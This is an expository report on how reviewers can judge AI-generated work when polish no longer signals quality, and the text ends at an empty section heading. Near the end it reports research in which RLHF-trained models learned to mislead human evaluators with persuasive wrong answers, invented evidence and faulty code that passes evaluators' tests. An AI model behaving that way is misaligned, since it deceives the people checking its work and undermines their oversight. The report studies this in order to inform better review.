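# Reviewing AI-generated work when its form does not show its quality

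## What reviewers infer from how work looks

In a review, someone other than the author examines a piece of work before other people rely on it. A software team reviews a proposed change to its program, a journal sends a manuscript to other researchers, and a manager or client reads a report before acting on it. Reviewers have to decide with incomplete knowledge, and they can pass work that has a consequential defect (a *false acceptance*) or turn away work that is sound (a *false rejection*). Closer checking reduces both errors, but reviewers mostly lack the time for it, so they check some things and infer the rest from how the work looks.

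*Form* here means everything a reader can see in a piece of work without checking whether it is right, including its prose, layout, length, tone and code style. *Substance* means whether the work is correct, supported and useful for its purpose. Form was decent evidence of substance for a long time. It is weaker evidence now because AI systems can write prose and code that look much the same whether the work is good or bad.

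### What review is for, and what it leaves unchecked

In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised the code inspection, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Inspections found defects, but they were slow and hard to schedule, and most teams moved to a lighter routine. An author submits a change (many platforms call it a *pull request*), and colleagues read it in a review tool, comment, and approve it or ask for revisions. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied this routine at Microsoft by watching 17 developers at work, classifying 570 review comments and surveying 873 programmers and 165 managers. Finding defects was the top reason people gave for reviewing, but only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, mainly minor, low-level logic errors. Much of the benefit was shared knowledge of the code and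 better solutions, and the main difficulty was understanding the change.

Peer reviewers of research also can do less than people expect of them. A commentary on published statistics, *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, points out that reviewers seldom have the data or the analysis code, and would not realistically have time to go through them anyway. Editors have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of the eight errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a larger test that used three papers with nine major errors each. Between 418 and 522 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* reviewed each paper, and on average they caught about three of the nine errors.

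All of those reviewers were reading human work. An office report probably gets even less scrutiny, since the manager who receives it wants to know whether to act on it and rarely reworks the analysis. Fahn and Li, writing about generative AI in organisations, describe length, polish and coherence as the "imperfect but informative signals of effort" that managers used to rely on.

### Why polish used to carry information

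The standard account of why such signals work comes from the economics of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what an employer could learn from a job applicant's education when applicants choose how much of it to get. He argued that education can separate able from less able applicants only if it requires less money, time or strain from the able ones. If it requires the same from everyone, applicants who face the same wage offers make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it. A *costly signal* is a visible feature that indicates quality because it is harder to produce for people whose work is poor.

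Spence's example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the weaker group *y* and the stronger group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers get no education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and stronger workers get *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any threshold between 1 and 2, and the employer then sorts the two groups perfectly. Education adds nothing to anyone's productivity in this example and separates the groups only because it costs the weaker group more.

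The same arithmetic applies to writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting a report accepted is worth six hours of effort to its author. A strong author can write a clear and consistent report in three hours because she already understands the analysis. A weak author needs ten because he has to work out what he does not understand or find a way to write around it. Submitting leaves her three hours ahead but would leave him four hours behind, so only she submits, and a reviewer who accepts clear reports gets the strong author's work. If a tool lets both of them produce a clear report in half an hour, each comes out five and a half hours ahead, both submit, and the reviewer cannot tell the reports apart by their clarity.

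Polish stops separating strong authors from weak ones when it takes both the same time, not merely when it takes little time. If the tool had cut both times to a tenth, to 18 minutes and one hour, reviewers could have demanded ten times as much polish and restored the old separation. When the times are equal, no standard can separate the two groups. In Spence's example, if reaching the threshold costs both groups the same amount *c*, the weaker group stays out only when 2 − *c* is below 1, and the stronger group goes in only when 2 − *c* is above 1, which cannot both be true. Real tools presumably leave some difference, since an able author can still steer and correct the output better, so the signal should weaken but may not disappear. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found roughly this pattern on a freelancing platform, where tailored written proposals predicted good work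 before language models spread and did so much less afterwards.

Spence also observed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, so the difficulty of acquiring the signal stands in for that reputation. Reviewers of ordinary work could often rely on both difficulty and reputation, because weak authors found it hard to produce polished work and reviewers could usually remember the author's earlier work.

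### Three properties of generators

In this report, the *generator* is the AI system that produced a piece of work, and the *submitter* is the person or organisation that hands it in and has to answer for it. Three properties of generators matter to a reviewer. They are fluent, they are cheap to run, and by default they do not continue as the same author from one piece of work to the next.

People who do not understand something tend to write about it badly. The paragraph on the statistical model may be vague, the notation may change halfway through, or a function may have a strange name and a commented-out line. Experienced reviewers treat such rough patches as warnings and check them closely, and if a manuscript is sloppy throughout, they check all of it more closely. This works because the author's weak grasp of the material causes both the rough patch and the error. It doesn't work for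 AI-generated text, which is about as smooth where it is wrong as where it is right, so reviewers can no longer use rough writing to decide where to look for errors.

Some evidence for this comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, for which Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company. They asked those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI tools arrived what had changed. On descriptions of code changes, 47% said missing context had become less common and 20% said more common. On subtly incorrect code, 40% saw more of it and 26% saw less. A few hundred people answered each question, from memory, so the figures don't measure the number of defects. Still, the descriptions reviewers read seem to have improved while errors that are harder to see became more common. One interviewee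 described a generated fix that solved the reported problem but also damaged the way people ordinarily view their mail, which the team noticed only after the code was merged.

The second habit is treating effort as a filter. When a proposal took three days to write, its author had three days to notice that the idea was bad, so many weak proposals never reached a reviewer. A long report was evidence that someone had at least spent time on the subject. This filter disappears when AI can produce the work with little effort, and a report's length is then little evidence that anyone has checked its references. Fahn and Li give the example of Deloitte Australia, which agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report after readers found citations to nonexistent papers and a misattributed legal quotation.

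The effort of producing work also limited what people put in it. Programmers seldom wrote features that nobody wanted, so the presence of code suggested that someone had meant to include it. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he now keeps asking authors whether they intended certain additions, and that often they did not.

Checking work has not become easier at the same rate as producing it. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, argue that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning before judging it, while the writer gains that understanding along the way. They do not measure this. The claim seems too strong for some work, since a wrong citation takes minutes to expose, but plausible for a long analysis with many dependent steps. The AI Scientist, an automated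 research system they cite, reportedly produces complete papers for under $15 each, which is less than it would cost to have a reviewer read one properly.

### Authors who do not persist

A *non-persistent* generator carries no memory, reputation or accountability from one piece of work to the next. Users can deliberately supply some memory, for instance by giving the system a file of project conventions. If they don't, reviewers lose much of what they used to know about an author.

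With AI-generated work, reviewers lose an obvious guide to quality, the author's track record. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, asking each matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. For human work, 77.9% said the author's track record influenced their initial trust, and 72.5% said the author's familiarity with that part of the system did. For AI work, only 44.1% said the same of the prompter's familiarity. A developer in the study by Newman and colleagues said he used to review code less rigorously when it came from colleagues whose code reliably worked, but now he has to treat every change as though an intern had written it.

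Reviewers also relied on consistency across one author's work. If a colleague always handled errors carefully but was weak on database queries, her reviewer concentrated on the queries. If two chapters of a report held up under close checking, the reviewer had some reason to trust the third, because the same person with the same habits had written it. Generated chapters may come from separate sessions with different instructions and source material, so care in one is weaker evidence of care in another. Criticism also does not reliably carry over to later work. One interviewee reported blocking a change and receiving a very similar one a month later. But more survey respondents said that the same kinds of mistakes now recur across changes less often (32%) than said more often (24%). Better tools or shared instructions may explain this, but the data do not show whether they do.

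Reviewers also draw on the author's answer when they ask why the work was done a certain way. A person who made a choice can usually name the alternatives they rejected, and failing to answer is informative too. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said that authors who cannot explain or justify a change had become more common, and 26% said less common. Rahman and colleagues found that 70.9% of their respondents ask the author for clarification when verifying difficult logic in human work, while 50.0% ask the prompter when the work is AI-generated. Reviewers can ask the generator instead, and it will give a fluent reason, but that reason is also generated text and may not match how the code came about. A few respondents complained that such explanations left them less certain than before.

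### What does persist

A person still submits generated work, and over several submissions a reviewer can learn whether that person reads what they hand in, can defend it, and comes back to fix it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 57.5% named the expertise of the human prompter as an influence on their trust in AI work. A separate paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reports that respondents did not treat AI authorship in itself as grounds for rejection. The effort they were willing to spend depended on whether the work arrived with a limited scope, a rationale, some validation and a person who would own it afterwards. However, a reputation earned by writing good code is only indirect evidence of how well someone checks code they did not write.

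The model version also persists until its developer changes or withdraws it. Reviewers can learn its usual faults and look for them. Developers in both surveys mention one such fault, duplicating functions that already exist in the project. Reviewers can also learn how often that version gets a given kind of task right. But this rate is an average over many users and instructions, so it helps reviewers decide how suspicious to be of the version's work overall but is little help in judging a particular piece. That may partly explain why only 32.3% of the respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* counted the AI tool's reputation among their reasons for trust.

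### How far polish should move a reviewer

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the loss exact. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of soundness after seeing polish = odds before × (share of sound work that is polished ÷ share of unsound work that is polished)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence changes nothing.

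In a hypothetical stream of submissions, 60% are sound, so the odds that any one of them is sound are 1.5. If 80% of the sound work and 20% of the unsound work is polished, polish has a likelihood ratio of 4. Seeing that a submission is polished then raises the odds to 6 and the probability that it is sound from 60% to about 86%. If everyone uses a generator, and 98% of the sound work and 95% of the unsound work is polished, the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.03. Polish then raises the odds only to about 1.55 and the probability to about 61%.

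| Out of 1,000 submissions | Polish on 80% of sound and 20% of unsound work | Polish on 98% of sound and 95% of unsound work |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and sound | 480 | 588 |
| Polished and unsound | 80 | 380 |
| Rough and sound | 120 | 12 |
| Rough and unsound | 320 | 20 |
| Chance that a polished piece is sound | 86% | 61% |
| Chance that a rough piece is sound | 27% | 38% |

A reviewer who accepted everything polished and rejected everything rough would make 200 mistakes in the first case, with 80 false acceptances and 120 false rejections. In the second case, the same rule would produce 380 false acceptances and 12 false rejections, for a total of 392 mistakes, compared with 400 if the reviewer accepted everything. Roughness is still a bad sign in the second case, but only 32 of 1,000 submissions are rough, so it rarely helps.

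The share of sound work is 60% in both columns. The calculation does not assume that generated work is worse than human work, and the result would be much the same if generated work were better. If 80% of submissions were sound and polish were still nearly universal, a polished piece would have an 80.5% chance of being sound, almost the same as the 80% the reviewer started with. General suspicion does not help reviewers tell sound work from unsound work either. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 64.9% said that they begin with less trust in AI-authored changes than in human ones. That may be fair on average, but it lowers the starting odds for every piece alike. A reviewer who acts on it without further evidence can accept less unsound work only by rejecting more sound work.

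## Whether good presentation still indicates good work

Researchers have begun to measure how well polish still indicates quality in scientific manuscripts and job applications. They rarely observe quality directly, so they use a stand-in such as publication or a job offer, and the reliability of their findings depends largely on how closely the stand-in tracks quality.

How reviewers should treat polish also depends on whether the data show that the signal is weaker, absent or reversed. It is *weaker* if its likelihood ratio has moved towards 1 but is still above it, so that polished work is still somewhat more likely to be sound than rough work. It is *absent* if the ratio is 1, and *reversed* if the ratio is below 1, so that polished work is less likely to be sound. Reviewers can keep using a weaker signal if they give it less weight, but they should ignore an absent one, and they could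 treat a reversed one as a warning.

### Complex prose in scientific manuscripts

The main evidence for a reversal comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are manuscripts posted publicly, usually before peer review. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, which covers fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science. The biology server bioRxiv supplied 221,000, and 676,000 came from SSRN, which holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities.

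Nobody had recorded which authors used a language model, so the team estimated it from the wording of abstracts. They treated abstracts from before 2023 as human-written, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word occurred in the two sets. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its vocabulary was close enough to that of the rewritten set.

To measure how complex the writing was, they used the Flesch Reading Ease score with its sign reversed. The standard formula is:

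Flesch score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43. One with 28 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 18, which counts as more complex. The score does not measure whether the sentences are clear, well ordered or true. Complexity in this sense is not quite the same as polish, and a good editor might see it as a lack of polish.

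The team used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints posted since the start of 2023. In all three repositories, manuscripts with no sign of AI assistance were more likely to be published if their writing was more complex, whereas AI-assisted manuscripts were less likely to be. The AI-assisted manuscripts also had more complex writing on average. The pattern held after controlling for month and field, and when the team replaced the Flesch score with syllables per word, a count of participial clauses, or a measure of promotional language.

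They then repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its referees' reports even for rejected papers. Here they used the referees' scores instead of publication, and again the relationship was positive for unassisted papers and negative for assisted ones. (The paper puts the total for this part of the work at 264,125 manuscripts, although its four subtotals add up to 276,040. The gap probably doesn't affect the direction of the result.)

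Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". They read the lower publication rate as a sign of weaker science. But publication decisions and the ICLR referee scores both come from people who have read the prose. If referees recognise a generated style and dislike it, they will mark such papers down even when the science is just as good, and the correlation will look the same. Neither measure can rule this out. An outcome that doesn't depend on a reader's taste, such as whether the results replicate, would separate the two explanations. Publication by a fixed date is also a crude measure, since a preprint from spring 2024 had hardly any time to get through a journal, although controlling for the month partly corrects for this.

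The researchers also say that they have not identified a causal effect and that authors who adopt these tools may differ from those who don't. They add that their method almost certainly misses people who edit the output heavily, so the AI-assisted group contains too many authors who left the model's wording alone. Within that group, more complex language may simply mean more unedited machine text, in which case the reversal would be due to authors not revising, not to complex language. This is speculative, though it fits what researchers have found about job applicants who edit generated letters. The data end before reasoning models arrived, and the relationship could reverse again as the tools and their styles change.

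Even if the reversal is real, reviewers can use it only if they know which manuscripts are AI-assisted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 1,000 manuscripts are assisted, and that the assisted ones are more often complex:

| | Complex manuscripts published | Plain manuscripts published |
|---|---|---|
| 500 unassisted | 75 of 150 (50%) | 140 of 350 (40%) |
| 500 AI-assisted | 126 of 350 (36%) | 66 of 150 (44%) |
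| All 1,000 | 201 of 500 (40%) | 206 of 500 (41%) |

Complexity is a good sign in unassisted papers and a bad sign in assisted ones. A reviewer who can't tell which papers are assisted has only the combined result in the bottom row, where complexity indicates almost nothing about quality. So the signal can reverse among assisted papers and be absent from the pile as a whole. With a different mix of the two groups, the pile could still show a signal, but a weaker one than in either group alone.

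AI assistance doesn't seem to be a reliable mark of poor work. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analyzes 69,209 health informatics articles, which a classifier sorted into assisted and unassisted, and concludes that assistance is "not simply a marker of lower-quality or less serious scholarship". But the sample includes only articles indexed in PubMed, so it can't show what happened to manuscripts that journals rejected.

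### What AI-text detectors measure

Several companies sell software that estimates whether a text came from a language model. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two such detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half of the abstracts dated from 2013 to 2015, before modern language models were available, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. The researchers also tested versions that a Google model had rewritten or produced from scratch, and passed the texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to evade detection.

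| Text, at the detectors' 50% threshold | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| Abstracts a model had reworded, both periods | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| Abstracts a model had written from the article, both periods | 97% | 84–85% |
| All model-written versions after the humanizer | 2–3% | 4% |

Some of the flags on recent originals may be correct, because some authors may have used a model. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts, compared with 2% of those in chemistry. Someone who openly submits an abstract that a model improved is far more likely to set off a detector than someone who generates the whole text and runs it through a humanizer.

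Even a perfect detector would identify only where the wording came from, so it would flag a careful study whose author used a model to fix her English and pass an invented result that someone had typed by hand. Karr and colleagues note that a low score does not establish quality either, since they did not check whether the rewriting had preserved the scientific meaning. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI in the research process, likewise separates detecting AI use from judging a manuscript's scientific strength, and calls the second more important and harder. It reports that major venues are moving from detection towards asking authors to declare their AI use.

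Detectors may also complicate the evidence on complex prose. Karr and colleagues found that scores from both detectors rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary. Kusumegi and colleagues used a different detector, but if its scores follow the same pattern, it would tend to put human-written abstracts with many long words in the AI-assisted group. Some of that group's extra complexity would then come from these misclassified abstracts.

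### Proposals and cover letters

Data from hiring platforms avoid part of this problem because the platform records who used its own writing tool. Galdin and Silbert, who found, as noted earlier, that tailored proposals lost much of their predictive value, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com and the 2.7 million applications submitted for them between January 2021 and July 2024. Workers on the site apply with a short written proposal and a price.

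To measure tailoring, they had a language model grade each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. The other four were about general quality, including clear English and a professional tone. Questions about the job counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got zero on those questions. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

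Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250. In data from late March 2024 onwards, one standard deviation was worth $14.85. This 42% fall probably understates the change, because scores had spread out and one standard deviation had become a bigger difference in tailoring. Per point on the 18-point scale, the estimates imply a drop from about $9.20 to $3.30, or nearly two-thirds.

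These prices show what employers believed proposals were worth, which may differ from what they were actually worth. Job outcomes are a better test. Better proposals predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully before language models spread, but not afterwards. Employers were therefore still paying something for a feature that had apparently stopped predicting success. Outcomes exist only for workers who got the job, and someone hired despite a poor proposal presumably had other strengths, which hides part of any relationship between proposals and success. But this was equally true in the earlier period, when the relationship was still detectable.

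The link between tailoring and effort reversed, at least for some proposals. In the earlier period, the same worker wrote more tailored proposals when she spent longer on them. Among later proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those that took *less* time scored higher on tailoring. An employer who took a highly tailored proposal as a sign of effort would have been wrong about these more often than right. In this one market, tailoring also became a weaker guide to what employers would pay and no longer predicted completed work.

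Galdin and Silbert also estimated who would gain and lose if proposals carried no information. They fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT, in which more able workers need less effort to write a good proposal, and then simulated the same market without proposals, so that employers had only prices and what they could see of a worker's background. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. These results describe a simulated extreme case, not what happened after 2022, and Galdin and Silbert used the model to infer workers' ability from prices and effort.

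In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same platform before and after 19 April 2023, when it launched a one-click proposal writer for members on its more expensive plans. They analyzed about 5.8 million applications from eight months of that year, measuring tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who used to send generic letters gained most from access to it.

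The relationship between tailoring and a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, weakened by 52% after the launch. (Cui and colleagues put it at 51% in an earlier version.) The relationship between tailoring and a job offer disappeared. The fall was 51% among employers who had hired on the site before and 28% among those who had not. The relationship with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so workers who still did their own tailoring got less credit for it. The platform's tool may not have caused all of this, because GPT-4 had come out only a month earlier and some workers without access to the tool were surely using GPT-4.

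Even before the launch, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks after Cui and colleagues accounted for the other things they could measure. It made a clear difference on average over thousands of applications, but employers could learn little from it about a single applicant. Cui and colleagues also found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. Employers may have made up for the loss of this signal by giving more weight to work histories, or they may not have lost much.

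*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that applicants' access to generative AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes in screening. Suppose an applicant has good ideas but poor English, and evaluators used to hold her English against her. A tool that corrects everyone's English removes that source of error, along with whatever information fluency carried. Researchers who work in a second language may be in her position. According to Kusumegi and colleagues, they increased their output most after adopting these tools.

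### What presentation can still reveal

Some parts of a document are harder to generate well than others. In spring 2024, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Labor Market Signals*, with 137 students at the Dutch universities of Tilburg and Utrecht. Each student wrote a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. Some could use the free version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, and the others could not. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing that there were two groups.

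Letters from the ChatGPT group had 39% fewer grammatical errors and got higher grades, by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Weaker applicants' grades rose most. Yet recruiters were no more likely to want to interview these applicants. Recruiters cared mainly about clarity and the applicant's motivation, and neither improved. ChatGPT tidied up the introduction and conclusion, but it gave students little help with explaining why they wanted the job, though they asked repeatedly. It also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read and cancelled the benefit of better grammar.

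In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at guessing which had been written with ChatGPT's help. When the researchers told them which had, their ratings didn't change on average, but they rated the best unassisted letters higher and were more willing to invite those applicants.

Galdin and Silbert also found that, before language models, employers on Freelancer.com paid for evidence that an applicant had engaged with the job, while the price they put on general quality, such as correct English and a professional tone, was not distinguishable from zero. Surface finish may never have been informative in that market. Employers learned more from detail that an applicant could supply only by reading the job post and thinking about it. Generators can now supply much of that detail if given the job post. They can't supply information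 that nobody gave them, like a student's actual reasons for wanting a job or an analyst's reason for dropping three months of data. Such information is still useful to a reviewer, but the reviewer would have to check it because a generator can also invent it.

There is also some evidence that revising an AI draft makes a difference readers notice. Over 75% of the letters written with Freelancer.com's tool were sent within a minute of the worker clicking the button to generate a draft. Comparing applications by the same worker, Cui and colleagues found that about 3.2 more minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, a large difference when the average chance is 0.44%. Employers couldn't see how long workers spent editing, so if the editing helped, it must have been through changes to the text. But workers may also take more trouble over jobs that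 suit them, which they would have been more likely to win anyway. Cui and colleagues say that their result is not causal, and workers who had written better letters before the tool was introduced also spent longer editing its drafts.

### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

A generator will state its confidence as a number if a user asks. If the numbers were accurate, this feature of form would be very useful, because a reviewer could check the doubtful claims first.

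A system's stated confidence can be right in two senses, called *calibration* and *discrimination*. A system is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates if it gives correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out the usual measures. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the confidence in an answer and *z* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better for both. The same paper points out that a system can have a calibration error of zero without discriminating at all, if it states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

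Take three hypothetical systems that each get 70 of 100 answers right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right) and 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 |

The confidence of the system that always states 70% matches its accuracy on average, but it doesn't help a reviewer find the errors. Only the last system does, because 25 of its 30 errors are in the half that it marked as doubtful. So a report that a model is "well calibrated" is not enough for a reviewer who has to decide which claims to check.

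Current models fall short on calibration. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for review because reviewers most need a warning on hard tasks. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 leading models by their Brier scores. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a random baseline with calibrated confidence, despite answering reasonably well. Choosing a more accurate model therefore doesn't guarantee more trustworthy confidence figures.

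The evidence on whether models' confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones looks even worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in their correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions and finds no clear difference. The experimenters also presented answers as if they had come from the user. For one group of wrong answers, the models' confidence was close to zero when the answers were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. If this holds more widely, part of the problem is that confidence depends on whom an answer is attributed to, and a reviewer might learn more by presenting the model's claim as someone else's. This is only a guess, since the result comes from one type of question.

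Models' internal activity seems to indicate their accuracy better than their stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one pattern in that activity that tracks fairly well whether an answer is correct, and another, almost unrelated pattern that tracks the confidence the model expresses. Adjusting the second pattern to match the first substantially reduced calibration error. A reviewer who has only the finished text can't do this, but developers could, so stated confidence may become more reliable. Some of the overconfidence apparently comes from later stages of training, including training on human ratings.

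These results all concern numerical confidence ratings given on request. Ordinary reports express confidence in words like "clearly" and "probably", and the results don't settle whether those words track correctness. They may not, since training that inflates the numbers could plausibly inflate the tone too. A submitter can also change the tone or length with a single instruction. A reviewer who sees three careful paragraphs of caveats can't tell from them alone whether someone found those problems in the work or just asked for a balanced style.

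## How reviewers respond to polished work in large volume

A weaker signal of quality does harm only if reviewers keep trusting it. Researchers have looked for two kinds of failure. A reviewer may read a submission with the usual care but miss a defect because everything around it looks finished, or may inspect each submission less because more of them arrive. A manager who sees only a list of approvals can't tell these failures apart, but they need different remedies. A reviewer lulled by good presentation needs a prompt to look harder, while one with too many submissions may already know they deserve a closer look but not have the time.

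### Flaws in a finished-looking draft

Atlassian, which sells software for teamwork, tested how presentation affects reviews. Its researchers wrote a proposal to reduce employees' IT support requests and planted two flaws in it. The proposal set up a self-help site but had no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site, not by a fall in requests. Each of 903 office workers reviewed one of three versions, chosen at random. The first had no AI polish, the second had been tidied by an AI tool, and the third was the tidied version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

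Reviewers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan than reviewers of the rough one, and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, and 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort. Reviewers were randomly assigned to a version, so the difference between the versions very probably caused these results. None of the studies of real code review below supports as strong a causal conclusion. But this is a company's own study of a single document, and Atlassian doesn't give the underlying detection rates, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. If the 22% is a relative fall and 80% of readers caught the flaw in the rough version, about 62% caught it in the polished one. If only 20% caught it in the rough version, about 16% caught it in the polished one, and most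 reviewers would have missed it in either. The researchers also used a language model to classify the reviewers' written answers, which adds some unknown error.

It isn't clear why the reviewers missed more. Atlassian says that rough work puts readers on guard and polished work makes them relax. But readers of the polished version spent 62% more time on their reviews and read 31% more slowly, so they were hardly skimming. The AI tool had added formatting and replaced plain words with business language. The new wording may have made the flaws harder to notice, in which case the problem is bad style rather than good presentation. Testing a version edited into short, plain sentences would have helped to separate these explanations.

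Polish made no meaningful difference to detection among managers or workers aged 46 and over, while workers under 30 and entry-level staff missed many more flaws. Atlassian concludes that experience protects reviewers. That is plausible, but managers and older workers presumably overlap a good deal, and effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. Some programmers' accounts also conflict with this conclusion. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort blog articles and Reddit threads by practitioners. It quotes a complaint that senior engineers approve code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs. Such a complaint isn't a measurement, but it is a reason to apply a team's safeguards to senior staff too.

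### Answers trained to win approval

Atlassian's experiment did not reward the AI tool for flaws that went unnoticed. But developers can unintentionally train a model to produce errors that people overlook. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters tend to miss some kinds of error, outputs with those errors score well and become more common.

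*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The researchers already knew which outputs were right, so they could count how often people accepted a wrong one. They compared only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training.

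| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model built from general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, and the evaluators worked no less carefully. The readers used their full three minutes throughout, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students gave up following the code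 and relied on their tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the answers were actually correct, the models misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the original code that the model saw only the first 482 of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each story, which they estimate left out the information needed for 86–88% of the questions. The model could therefore rarely learn the right answer. The reward model saw none of the story and could not recognise a right answer, so persuasive writing was the main way to raise the score. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this for only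 one of the three setups and did not repeat the human part of the study. Some of the original pattern also vanished when they gave the newer model the shortened stories, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation.

The original researchers say, in a reply published with Chandna and colleagues' critique, that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest AI companies. They add that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long source. A developer wouldn't ordinarily choose to train a model this way, though the setup may fairly represent a busy reviewer. The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading to this degree. It weakens the result for the programs less, since Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if cut-off inputs explained most of the effect there.

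Even if the training was unrealistic, people did accept more wrong answers from a model trained to convince a judge who could not see the evidence. These were small models from 2024, so the percentages are of little use for estimating how often reviewers accept wrong answers from current models.

### Duplicated code and mild comments

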